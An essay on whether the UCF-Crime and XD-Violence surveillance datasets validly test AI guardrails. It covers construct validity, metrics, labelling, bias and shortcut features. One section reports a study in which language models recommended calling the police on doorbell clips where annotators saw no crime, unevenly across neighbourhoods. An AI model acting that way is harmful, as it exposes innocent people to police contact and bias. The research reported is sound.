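# Whether violence and crime video datasets measure the harms AI guardrails must catch

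## What guardrails are for and what makes a test of them valid

A guardrail is a model or filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and flags or blocks harmful content. Early guardrails read only text. Newer ones also take images, sound and video, so their developers need labelled video to train and score them. Some have borrowed it from computer vision, where researchers had collected footage of fights, robberies and accidents to train surveillance systems to detect such events. Two of these collections, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, now serve as tests of guardrails for AI assistants. How much a good score on them means depends on what a guardrail is supposed to catch and what makes a test valid.

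A silent clip from a shop's security camera might show a man threatening the cashier and emptying the till. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests its guardrail on footage of this kind, with no accompanying text, and instructs the guardrail to decide whether "the human user's request" is harmful. The clip clearly shows a crime, but it is much less clear what anyone has requested. The shop's owner might upload it to get a description of the man for the police, and another robber might upload the same clip to learn how the robbery went.

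### Three jobs

Guardrails do three jobs that are easy to confuse. One is to judge whether a user's request is harmful before the assistant answers it, which researchers call prompt harmfulness detection. Another is to judge the assistant's reply before the user sees it. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card of a guardrail for text and images, calls these input filtering and output filtering. It explains that input filtering blocks a harmful request before the assistant produces anything, while output filtering gives the assistant a chance to handle the request well and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

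The two judgements can differ within a single exchange. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines, only the request is harmful. Developers therefore keep the judgements separate. The instructions in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* restrict the guardrail to the last turn of the conversation, whether the user's or the assistant's. Zhu and colleagues have their model label the request and the reply in one pass, and in training they split the accuracy reward equally between the two labels.

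The remaining job, content screening, is to check whether a video or picture itself breaks a platform's or provider's rules, regardless of what anyone asks about it. OpenAI offers such a service for text and images, and illustrates it with a single frame from a war film. The classifier scores the frame above 0.8 for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1. That result is sensible for screening because the frame contains depicted harm, meaning violence, crime or injury that someone can see or hear. But a user who sends the same frame and asks which film it comes from has asked for nothing dangerous.

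A request filter exists to catch enabling requests, which would help someone cause harm if fulfilled, whether or not any accompanying image or video shows harm. Such a request can come with a photograph of an empty shop as easily as with footage of a robbery.

### How hazard taxonomies define violent crime

Developers use a hazard taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm with definitions, to specify what a guardrail must flag. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out an influential one, with twelve categories for testing chatbots, from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks. Under violent crimes, acceptable replies "may describe or contain information about violent crimes", while unacceptable replies "enable, encourage, or endorse the commission of violent crimes". The definition depends on what the words would help or urge someone to do, so a reply may recount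 a murder but not plan one. The category for non-violent crimes, which covers theft, has the same structure, so for this purpose the shop robbery could go in either.

That wording was deliberate, because the same taxonomy bans depiction of other harms. A reply fails if it contains or describes the sexual abuse of a child, and it fails under sexual content if it contains pornography. The taxonomy has no such ban for violence, and its guidance to annotators allows a character in a story to urge an accomplice to rob a bank, although the chatbot itself may not urge a user to do so.

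The guidance also requires annotators to "evaluate the responses, not the prompts", using the prompt only for context and for signs of what the user intends. Meta adopts the MLCommons definitions almost word for word in Llama Guard 4, including the "enable, encourage, or endorse" formula for violent crimes, and it too defines each category as a kind of response. Yet it offers the same model for classifying prompts. The natural way to apply these definitions to prompts is to call a request harmful when answering it would produce a forbidden response. Under this reading, a request again counts as harmful if answering it would enable a crime, and the presence of a crime in a video is not enough.

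MLCommons wrote all this for text, which leaves open whether video should get a different rule. An earlier version of the taxonomy, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), excluded descriptions of violent crime from the category. It also warned that nobody had yet tried the categories on images, audio or video, and that other media might need additional ones, such as "Graphic Violence". So MLCommons expected depicted violence to need its own heading rather than fall under the existing one. MLCommons' later *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on prompts that pair text with a picture, including a pilot set of more than 7,000. MLCommons is studying these prompts partly because some risks emerge only when text and picture combine.

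OpenAI already has separate categories for depiction and instruction. Its "violence" category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" and applies to text and images. Its "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift", and applies only to text. An image sent without text automatically scores 0 for "illicit", so a still from the robbery clip sent this way could be flagged for "violence" but not for "illicit".

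The clip thus has two defensible labels. It should be flagged under a rule about depicted violence, but probably not under the MLCommons rule for violent crime, extended to requests. A test that gives each clip one label has to be based on one of these rules, so its score measures how well a guardrail follows that rule.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring qualities such as personality or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a quality a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct it is said to measure. For AI tests, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as how far a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

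The term *construct validity* took hold through *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A committee of the American Psychological Association had spent 1950 to 1954 working out what test makers should check before they publish a test, and construct validity was the chief innovation in its report. The older checks needed a criterion, which is an independent measure of the outcome of interest. As Cronbach and Meehl describe the procedure, an investigator gives people the test, obtains the criterion measure and computes the correlation between the two. That works for a test meant to predict, say, exam results. It does not work when no outcome can stand in for the quality itself, so the case for such a test has to combine several sorts of evidence.

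Bean and colleagues trace one kind of evidence to a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which is convergent evidence. Tests of different traits should correlate less strongly, even when they share a method, which is discriminant evidence. If a shyness questionnaire and an honesty questionnaire rank people in nearly the same order, shy people may tend to be honest, but it is at least as likely that both results reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

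Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to computer science and showed how models can fail without it. Their clearest example is a kind of model that American hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. The hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the models predict which patients will have the greatest costs, on the assumption that cost tracks need. People with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Better predictions of cost would not have helped, because a model that matches its labels perfectly can still fail at its job if the labels measure something else.

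More data does not cure the problem either. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of a person's height as

measured height = true height + error.

The average of many height measurements approaches the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but it stays too high if everyone keeps their shoes on. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, follows standard usage in calling measurements with random errors unreliable and those with systematic errors invalid. Using ten times as many clips in a guardrail test reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for labels that answer the wrong question.

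AI tests often lack this kind of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) to be contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a quality without a settled meaning. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so these figures describe related tests rather than the video guardrail tests themselves.

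### Four questions for a guardrail test

Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into seven parts. For violence footage and guardrails, four questions do most of the work.

A valid test must cover the harms that the guardrail is meant to catch. Any test samples from a much larger set of possible items, and the sample can leave out whole categories. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict how well a language model will handle large numbers. Likewise, a dataset of robberies and street fights contains no fraud or poison recipes, and it contains no questions unless someone adds text. Reusing a dataset increases this risk because the sample was drawn for another purpose. About two in five of the benchmarks in the review reused existing material.

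A test's validity also depends on whether its labels mean what its users claim. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, whose documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to none, so the label reflects police activity as well as crime. With the shop clip, the test's users might treat the label "a robbery happens in this video" as if it meant "the user has made a harmful request". An annotator can identify the robbery by watching the clip, but needs to know what the user asked to judge the request.

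A model can also score well by using a shortcut feature, which is a cue that goes with the label in a dataset but is not what the label means. If most of the violent clips in a dataset were black and white and most of the harmless ones were in colour, a model could do well by checking for colour. Overall accuracy on test clips from the same source will not reveal the shortcut, because it works just as well on them. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to control for abilities they do not mean to measure and to study whether errors follow such confounders.

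Finally, scores on a valid test should agree with scores on other tests of the same thing and differ from scores on tests of different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to illustrate the first condition. If MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should converge to some degree. Guardrails' scores on crime footage should likewise bear some relation to their scores on harmful written requests. Checking the second condition requires a comparison with models that do something else, such as a plain crime detector that does not take a user or a request into account. If the detector scores as high as a guardrail, the test does not distinguish recognising crime from recognising harmful requests.

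Jacobs and Wallach warn, however, that agreement with a poorly validated test gives a false sense of security. COMPAS would probably correlate with other scores that also count arrests, and the correlation would hide the weakness they share. High scores on two collections of violent footage may show only that both contain violent footage. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so the four answers do not add up to a pass or a fail.

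### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Zhu and colleagues, like most people who test guardrails, report an F1 score with "harmful" as the positive class. The F1 score combines two simpler figures. Suppose a guardrail receives 100 requests, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 25 requests, and 15 of those are harmful.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
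- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. If 20 of 100 requests are harmful, a guardrail that flags all 100 has perfect recall but only 20% precision. Its F1 is 33%, while the ordinary average of the two would be 60%.

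F1 also depends on the mix of items. If half of the requests are harmful, a guardrail that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of about 67%, the same as the guardrail above. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test items is harmful.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits models that give each item a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The harmful item scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

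A good AUC does not guarantee that a guardrail will work well in use, because someone still has to choose the score at which it acts. The guardrail in this example has an AUC of 0.83 whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags one harmful and one harmless item, and its F1 is 50%. With a cut-off of 0.35, it flags both harmful items and the same harmless one, and its F1 rises to 80%.

Real guardrails can score well below the figures in such examples. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4's output filtering has a recall of 69% and an F1 of 61% in English on Meta's in-house test, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) of 11%. When the prompt includes a single image, recall drops to 41% and F1 to 38%. Meta does not publish competing models' scores beside these because, it says, those models typically do not follow the safety policy on which it trained Llama Guard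 4, so the scores would not be directly comparable.

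## How the violence and crime videos were collected and labelled

UCF-Crime (2018) and XD-Violence (2020) both come from research on automatic surveillance. Researchers built UCF-Crime for video anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual events, such as crimes or accidents, in mostly ordinary footage, and XD-Violence for the narrower task of detecting violence. For both datasets, they searched for footage, discarded some and labelled the rest. Those decisions limit what testing a guardrail on the videos can show.

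### UCF-Crime

Earlier datasets for anomaly detection were small, and most of their anomalies were harmless. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) lists several of these datasets. In UCSD Ped1 and Ped2, the anomalies are cyclists, skaters and carts on a walkway. In another dataset, people throw paper in staged scenes. Sultani and colleagues wanted real events that matter to public safety. They had a grant from the National Institute of Justice, part of the US Department of Justice, and wanted to help police, who have far more surveillance cameras than people to watch them. A useful system would raise an alarm when something abnormal happens and mark when it starts and ends.

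Ten trained annotators, whose experience with computer vision varied, looked for videos of 13 kinds of event chosen for their effect on public safety. They searched YouTube and LiveLeak, another video-sharing site, using several phrases for the same event, such as "car crash" and "road accident". To widen the search, they also used Google's translator to search in French, Russian, Chinese and other languages.

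The team then removed edited videos, pranks, news footage, compilations, hand-held recordings and anything else that did not come from a CCTV camera. They also discarded videos in which the anomaly was unclear. This left 950 videos with an anomaly, and the team gathered 950 normal ones under the same rules. The 1,900 videos last 128 hours in total, an average of about four minutes each.

The table condenses the definitions on the project page for *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*. The test count for each class is its total number of videos minus its training videos.

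| Class | What the videos show | All videos | Test videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Cruel or violent behaviour towards children, old people, women or animals | 50 | 2 |
| Arrest | Police arresting people | 50 | 5 |
| Arson | People deliberately setting fire to property | 50 | 9 |
| Assault | An attack on someone who does not fight back | 50 | 3 |
| Burglary | Thieves entering a building, without force against people | 100 | 13 |
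| Explosion | Something blowing apart, unless a person set it off on purpose | 50 | 21 |
| Fighting | Two or more people attacking one another | 50 | 5 |
| Road accident | Accidents involving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists | 150 | 23 |
| Robbery | Thieves taking money by force or threat, without shooting | 150 | 5 |
| Shooting | Someone shooting a person with a gun | 50 | 23 |
| Shoplifting | People stealing from a shop while posing as customers | 50 | 21 |
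| Stealing | People taking property or money, other than from a shop | 100 | 5 |
| Vandalism | Deliberate damage to property, including graffiti | 50 | 5 |
| Normal | No crime | 950 | 150 |

The name UCF-Crime is misleading for some of these classes. An arrest is usually lawful police work, a road accident may involve no offence, and the explosion class excludes deliberate explosions. These three classes make up 250 of the 950 anomalous videos, including 49 of the 140 in the test set. A bombing has no obvious class unless it counts as arson. The definition of the normal class doesn't clearly separate it from the accident class, because many accidents involve no crime.

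The test set also has a different mix of classes from the full dataset. Robbery is one of the two largest classes, yet only five of its 150 videos are in the test set. Shootings, road accidents, explosions and shoplifting make up 88 of the 140 anomalous test videos, while abuse, assault and fighting account for ten. At least one of those ten shows someone beating a dog. A model could miss all ten and still detect 93% of the anomalous test videos.

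#### Labels for training and testing

Each training video has a video-level label, which marks the whole video as anomalous or normal but does not say when the event happens. Marking exact times in all 1,610 training videos would have taken far more work. Sultani and colleagues manage without them by using multiple-instance learning, a method for learning from labels on groups of items. They cut each video into 32 segments, and a neural network gives every segment an anomaly score between 0 and 1. An anomalous video must contain at least one anomalous segment and a normal video contains none. The highest score in an anomalous video should therefore exceed the highest score in a normal one. For each pair of videos, the main part of the training loss is

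loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the anomalous video + highest score in the normal video).

If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.3. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 1.2, so training pushes the network to raise the first score and lower the second. Another term in the loss favours low scores for most segments, because real anomalies tend to be short. A further term favours smooth changes in score from one segment to the next, because video is continuous.

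Testing does require event times, because the researchers wanted to know whether the network finds the right moment. Several annotators marked the start and end of the event in each anomalous test video. The team averaged their answers into one start and one end per event, which hides how far the annotators disagreed. The network reached an AUC of 75.4%, against 65.5% for the best older method in the comparison. This AUC is calculated over individual frames, so a detector scores higher if it locates an event within a video.

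#### How clear the labels are

Sultani and colleagues acknowledge that anomalous behaviour, their central concept, "is quite subjective and can vary largely from person to person", and that the same behaviour can be normal in one setting and anomalous in another. Their detector raised a false alarm when people suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

Later users of the dataset also found problems with individual videos. For *HR-Crime*, Boekhoudt, Matei and colleagues (2021) went through UCF-Crime and kept the videos suited to studying anomalies in how people move. They report that some footage is unclear even to human viewers, although the original team had tried to discard such videos. They also warn of duplicates, because a video may show several anomalies or one that fits several classes. Under UCF-Crime's definitions, for instance, a man punching a passer-by is an assault,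 but the scene becomes a fight once the victim hits back.

Boekhoudt and colleagues excluded videos with non-human main actors, large crowds or no clear view of people, and videos longer than 100 minutes. This left 789 of the 950 anomalous videos. They kept all 50 shoplifting videos but only 68 of the 150 road accident videos, mostly because the people in the others were inside cars. Their test set contains no abuse videos, so it can't measure whether a model recognises people abusing other people.

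Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Surveillance Video-and-Language Understanding*, added written descriptions to the UCF-Crime videos so that investigators could search footage for a particular event in ordinary words, which the 13 class names do not allow. They removed 46 videos that were blurred, obstructed, speeded up or repeated, then had ten volunteers with computing backgrounds describe every event they could, ordinary or not. Three AI researchers checked the work after every 100 descriptions. The resulting dataset, UCF-Crime Annotation (UCA), has 23,542 sentences of about 20 words each, with start and end times to a tenth of a second.

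UCA adds written descriptions that the original dataset lacks. They cover what happens on screen, but not what a user might ask an AI system to do with the video.

### XD-Violence

For *Not only Look, but also Listen*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted more varied video than surveillance cameras provide, and they wanted sound, which UCF-Crime lacks. Gunfire or an explosion may be easier to hear than to see when a camera shakes. They also mention a use beyond surveillance, reviewing internet video, which is a form of content screening.

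XD-Violence contains 4,754 videos totalling 217 hours, drawn from 91 films and from YouTube. It includes cartoons, sport, video games, news, dashboard cameras and hand-held footage, much of which UCF-Crime would have rejected. For the film part, eight annotators with computing expertise watched films and cut out sections of varying length that clearly contained violence or clearly did not. They took both kinds from violent films and only non-violent sections from non-violent films. They then checked one another's work in two rounds to correct labels and remove unsuitable clips.

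For the YouTube part, the team searched by text and downloaded a large pool of candidates. They discarded silent videos, videos with only background sound, blurred or ambiguous scenes, and videos with very little violence. To keep a model from using the setting to classify a video as violent, they also gathered many non-violent videos whose backgrounds match those of the violent ones. They report no measurement of how closely the backgrounds match, and matching them does not remove other differences in how people filmed and edited the footage.

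The dataset has 2,405 violent and 2,349 non-violent videos. Training uses 3,954 of them, and the test set has 500 violent and 300 non-violent videos. The team split the videos at random many times and kept the split whose proportions suited them best. Each violent video has one to three class labels, listed in order of the events' importance. As with UCF-Crime, training relies on video-level labels, while several annotators marked the times of violent events in the test videos and the team averaged their answers.

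#### A definition that requires intent

Wu and colleagues introduce their classes with the World Health Organization's definition of violence. It covers "the intentional use of physical force or power", including threats, that harms or is likely to harm a group, another person or the person responsible. Psychological harm and deprivation both count. Wu and colleagues say that nobody has proposed a sufficiently general definition of violent events, even for physical violence alone. They use six classes of physical violence: abuse, car accident, explosion, fighting, riot and shooting. They chose these because the classes are clear, frequent, common in earlier datasets and dangerous to the public.

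The classes in XD-Violence are broader than the definition of violence in some ways and narrower in others. Drivers rarely intend a car accident, and a gas explosion may involve no intention. The definition also covers threats, self-harm and deprivation, none of which has its own class. In practice, "violent" in XD-Violence means something like "physically dangerous and easy to see or hear", which may be a sensible target for a surveillance alarm.

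In one test video of a car accident, Wu and colleagues' model continued to report violence after the point at which the annotators had marked the event as over. When the researchers watched the video, they found that the crash had finished but an overturned car was still in view, and the model had reacted to that. Under the World Health Organization's definition, neither the crash nor the wreck would count as violence unless someone had caused it intentionally.

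An earlier dataset, *VSD2014*, covers Hollywood films and short web videos and defines its target as "physical violence one would not let an 8-year-old child watch". That definition depends on how a scene affects its audience, so it suits someone who screens videos for children, while the World Health Organization's definition depends on what the attacker intends. Neither mentions what a user could do with an answer, which a definition for a request filter would need to cover.

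### Smaller datasets

Several smaller datasets follow the same pattern with shorter clips and fewer kinds of event. Wu and colleagues compare the earlier ones with their own dataset. *DVD* (2025) lists later ones and presents a newer dataset of 500 videos with frame-by-frame labels. The CCTV-Fights team at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU) searched YouTube for terms such as "CCTV Fight" and "Mugging", and rejected videos with heavy special effects or made by filming a screen. *Bus Violence* differs from all of these because the people in it were acting.

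| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fights | Ice hockey | 1,000 clips, 27 minutes in total | One per clip | Detecting fights |
| Violent-Flows | Streets, schools and sports events | 246 clips, 15 minutes in total | One per clip | Detecting violence in crowds |
| CCTV-Fights | YouTube videos from CCTV and mobile cameras | 1,000 videos, 18 hours in total | Start and end of each fight | Locating real fights |
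| RLVS | YouTube | 2,000 clips of 3–7 seconds, half of them violent | One per clip | Detecting violence |
| RWF-2000 | Surveillance footage | 2,000 clips of 5 seconds, half of them violent | One per clip | Detecting violence in surveillance footage |
| Bus Violence | Acted scenes on a moving bus | 1,400 clips | One per clip | Detecting violence on public transport |

These datasets can test a detector in different settings, but they add little variety of harm. Wu and colleagues count only one type of violence in each of Hockey Fights, Violent-Flows and CCTV-Fights. Doing well on all three shows that a guardrail can recognise fights on ice, in crowds and on the street, but it is almost no evidence that the guardrail can recognise theft or weapons.

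The videos also differ in length. In a five-second clip of a fight, the fight may fill nearly every frame, and Wu and colleagues criticise early methods for assuming that it does. The videos in UCF-Crime and XD-Violence are untrimmed, so the model must find a brief event in a longer recording, which is closer to what a security guard or content moderator faces.

### Which events reach a dataset

Each step by which a video reached UCF-Crime favoured some events over others. A robbery could enter the dataset only if a camera recorded it, someone with access to the recording posted it on YouTube or LiveLeak with words that matched a search, and an annotator found it clear enough to keep.

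The first step excludes harms that have no visible act. A bank's camera records an armed robbery but not a clerk's fraud at a keyboard, and without sound it misses spoken threats. Much abuse happens in private homes, where surveillance cameras are less common than in shops and streets. Neither UCF-Crime nor XD-Violence has a class for sexual violence. *A deep-learning approach to early identification of suggested sexual harassment from videos* (2023) instead used 500 images from six Indian fiction films, which a social scientist labelled. A model trained on such images learns how film-makers portray sexual violence, which may differ from how it looks outside films.

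Uploading adds another filter, because people share what they find alarming, funny or useful. Owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, for example, post clips on an app called Neighbors. Jain, Calacci and Wilson, whose experiment with these clips is described below, cite earlier research showing that people can use the app in ways that disproportionately depict people of colour as criminal and suspicious. If uploaders are more suspicious of some groups than others, a dataset built from their clips will probably reflect some of that bias, even if every annotator is careful.

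In their final selection, UCF-Crime excludes unclear anomalies and XD-Violence excludes ambiguous scenes. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where guardrails and security guards see plenty of unclear footage. Kronman and Zingerle's (2022) artwork *Suspicious Behavior* has visitors act as annotators, with ten seconds to decide whether a clip shows anything suspicious. They argue that accepting only videos on which annotators agree lets a dataset's curators keep control over how people interpret the images. Part of the work shows visitors UCF-Crime's classes and prompts them to ask which categories the curators chose and which they left out.

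The class sizes in UCF-Crime are also a poor guide to how common each event is. Every anomalous class has exactly 50, 100 or 150 videos, which suggests the team collected to a quota. The balance between anomalous and normal videos is artificial too. Sultani and colleagues point out that anomalies are rare in real footage, yet half of their videos contain one. In XD-Violence's test set, 62.5% of videos are violent. Equal numbers are convenient for training, but they make it hard to tell how many false alarms a system would raise over weeks of ordinary footage.

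### Who appears in the footage

No published audit appears to count the people in UCF-Crime or XD-Violence by race, or to sort the videos by country or region. The searches in several languages probably brought in footage from many places, but the search language is not enough to work out how many videos came from each. A search in French can return a clip from Canada or Senegal as well as France, and re-uploaded clips often lose the record of where they came from.

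The closest thing to an audit is a remark in the ethics section of Yuan and colleagues' paper. While writing descriptions of the UCF-Crime videos, they found that the videos "did not exhibit any particular focus on race or gender". They watched the videos closely but give no counts, so this is an impression. Most of the robbers in the dataset could still, for example, share one skin colour while most of the shoppers in the normal videos share another.

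The supplement to *Towards Surveillance Video-and-Language Understanding* reports a test with gender-neutral wording. The researchers replaced "man", "woman", "he" and "she" in their descriptions with "person", and "gunman" with "person with a gun", and retested one model on each of three tasks. In the task of finding the moment a sentence describes, the share of correct first guesses rose from 8.68% to 9.03% when a guess had to overlap the right period by 30%, but fell from 4.66% to 4.13% when it had to overlap by 50%. Scores for writing captions rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to a more uniform vocabulary.

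The test shows that word choice makes little difference to these models' scores. It does not measure who appears in the videos, or whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men. Measuring those would require labelling the people in the footage and comparing error rates between groups.

Such an audit would be feasible. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) audited a much larger collection of web images and captions that developers use to train models. With automatic labelling they had validated, they drew more than 276 million boxes around people and labelled perceived gender and race or ethnicity. They found that the dataset disproportionately links men, and people labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content. They also found that simple counts of which things appear together in the data predict 60–70% of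 the gender bias in the models CLIP and Stable Diffusion. These findings do not transfer directly to UCF-Crime, but they give a reason to check it, and auditing its 1,900 videos would take far less work.

### What counts as a crime on a home camera

People may see an event clearly and still be unsure what to call it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how language models handle that uncertainty, using clips from Ring doorbell cameras. Earlier researchers had collected 519,027 clips that residents had posted on Neighbors. Jain and colleagues selected clips from 2019 in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, each showing one person and lasting less than a minute, and hired online workers to label them.

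Two workers labelled each clip, and a third joined for the 40% of clips where they disagreed on any question, including the person's skin tone and gender. The final sample had 928 clips, of which 365, or about 39%, showed a theft or a break-in. Under the definitions, trying to open a vehicle's door counted as a break-in, but visiting an entrance and then running away did not count as a crime. Random draws produced few people with dark skin, so the researchers picked out more such clips themselves. These hand-picked clips made up 15% of the sample, so it is not a random sample of what Ring cameras record.

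The researchers showed up to ten frames of each clip to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and they repeated each prompt three times. Gemini identified a crime in none of its answers, GPT-4 in 0.5% and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases, and GPT-4 in 20%. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, so its 20% is a share of the remaining answers.

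The models also recommended calling the police when the human annotators had seen no crime. Claude did so in 43.0% of such cases, Gemini in 38.5% and GPT-4 in 11.9%. Claude and Gemini gave different kinds of answer about the police on 65.4% of the clips.

Jain and colleagues used a statistical model to test how the answers varied with the activity in each clip, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and the character of the neighbourhood. These factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation, depending on the language model, and skin tone had little influence. With the other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though the prompts did not mention where the clip came from. Among clips that did show a crime, however, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white neighbourhoods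 (64.7% of the time) than in others (51.8%).

These models are long out of date, and their exact rates are now of historical interest, but the two questions still differ in kind. An annotator can often tell by watching whether someone took a parcel, but whether to call the police is a matter of judgement, and Jain and colleagues treat it as having no correct answer against which to score a model. A label such as "anomalous" or "harmful" records both that something happened and that it deserves a response, and annotators who agree on the first may still disagree on the second.

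Later papers also address the problem. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the doorbell example as a case of models applying norms inconsistently. *FairLens* (2026) includes questions for vision-language models about whether a person in a picture looks like a threat or appears to be committing a crime.

The most informative follow-up, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), uses text. The researchers gave eleven language models transcripts of emergency calls, changed a single detail about the suspect, such as religious appearance, gender or race, and measured how much this shifted the priority the model gave the call. The average shift was 0.015 on their scale when the call described violence in progress and 0.207 when the signs of a threat were ambiguous. The 34 largest shifts all came from ambiguous calls.

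If the same holds for video, a model is most likely to treat people unequally on the kind of clips that were discarded from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence as unclear. A guardrail could then score well on either dataset and still be biased in unclear cases. Nobody has shown that the pattern carries over from call transcripts to video, and a test made of clear cases is poorly suited to checking whether it does.

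### Consent and privacy

Neither Sultani and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues describe asking the people in the footage for permission, and Yuan and colleagues find no explicit mention of privacy or ethical concerns in UCF-Crime. In Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, the researcher Adam Harvey says that makers of such databases rarely sought consent, and some who did still included people who had not given it.

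In *YouTube, Google, Facebook*, Legewie and Nassauer discuss informed consent, privacy and harm to participants among the main ethical concerns in research on online video. All three are acute for crime footage, since a clip may show a victim during an attack, or be labelled "Robbery" when no court has convicted the person shown. Acted scenes like those in *Bus Violence* avoid most of these problems, but they only show how people imitate violence.

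Reuse makes it harder for the people filmed to keep track of the footage. People uploaded these videos to a website, Sultani and colleagues turned them into training data for surveillance, and guardrail developers now use them to test AI assistants. Yuan and colleagues ask others to use UCA only for academic and research purposes, but they released it under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

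## Cues other than violence that let a model score well

Shopkeepers may post footage of a theft, but they rarely post footage of the same shop on an ordinary day. Researchers who build a dataset from the web therefore take much of their ordinary footage from other cameras in other places. The crime videos and the ordinary ones can then differ in colour, sharpness, camera height, type of building and other ways unrelated to crime. Any of these differences can become a shortcut feature that lets a model score well without recognising violence.

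### How a shortcut gets into a model

A model trained with video-level labels can easily learn shortcuts, because the segment that gives a crime video its high score need not contain the crime. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dataset in which a van explodes at a petrol station, with no video of the same van filling up and driving away. A model trained on it could learn that vans or petrol stations are anomalies. The quiet minutes before the explosion could correct this mistake, but the label does not mark where they are.

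Liu and colleagues list UCF-Crime and XD-Violence among the datasets that lack normal and abnormal videos of the same scene, even though XD-Violence has matched backgrounds.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on ShanghaiTech, a surveillance dataset with normal and abnormal videos from 13 locations. They trained a detector called PEL on normal videos from six locations and abnormal videos from four others. On videos from the three remaining locations, it reached an AUC of 94.55% with a false alarm rate of 0.38%. They then tested it on abnormal videos from the six locations that had supplied normal training videos, and on normal videos from the four that had supplied abnormal ones. The AUC fell to 16.35% and the false alarm rate rose to 44.10%.

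An AUC of 16% is far worse than guessing. The detector usually ranked ordinary frames from the "abnormal" places above real anomalies in the "normal" ones. It had also learned something about anomalies, since it did not fail at the new locations, but in familiar places the location affected its scores more than the event did.

The experiment is an extreme case, since a network can easily memorise ten locations. UCF-Crime's training videos come from far more places, so any shortcut a model learns from them is more likely to be a property that many videos share.

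### What detectors respond to in ordinary footage

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, searched all of UCF-Crime for such properties. They sorted its videos by twelve factors, each with two opposing groups. Some factors concern the recording, such as colour or greyscale, sharp or blurred, and close or wide view, and others concern the content, such as indoors or outdoors and few people or many. One annotator did most of the sorting by eye, while the researchers computed sharpness and motion automatically. They call sharpness "resolution", although all UCF-Crime videos are distributed at the same pixel size. They left a video out of the comparison for any factor where it did not clearly fit either group.

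They then ran existing detectors and kept only the scores for normal frames, in which no crime is happening. For each video they averaged those scores, and for each factor they computed

bias-AUC = P(a video from group 1 scores higher than one from group 2) + ½ × P(the two score the same).

Here P is the probability when someone draws one video at random from each group. A detector that ignores the factor gets 0.5. Group size does not change this neutral value, though a small group makes the estimate less precise.

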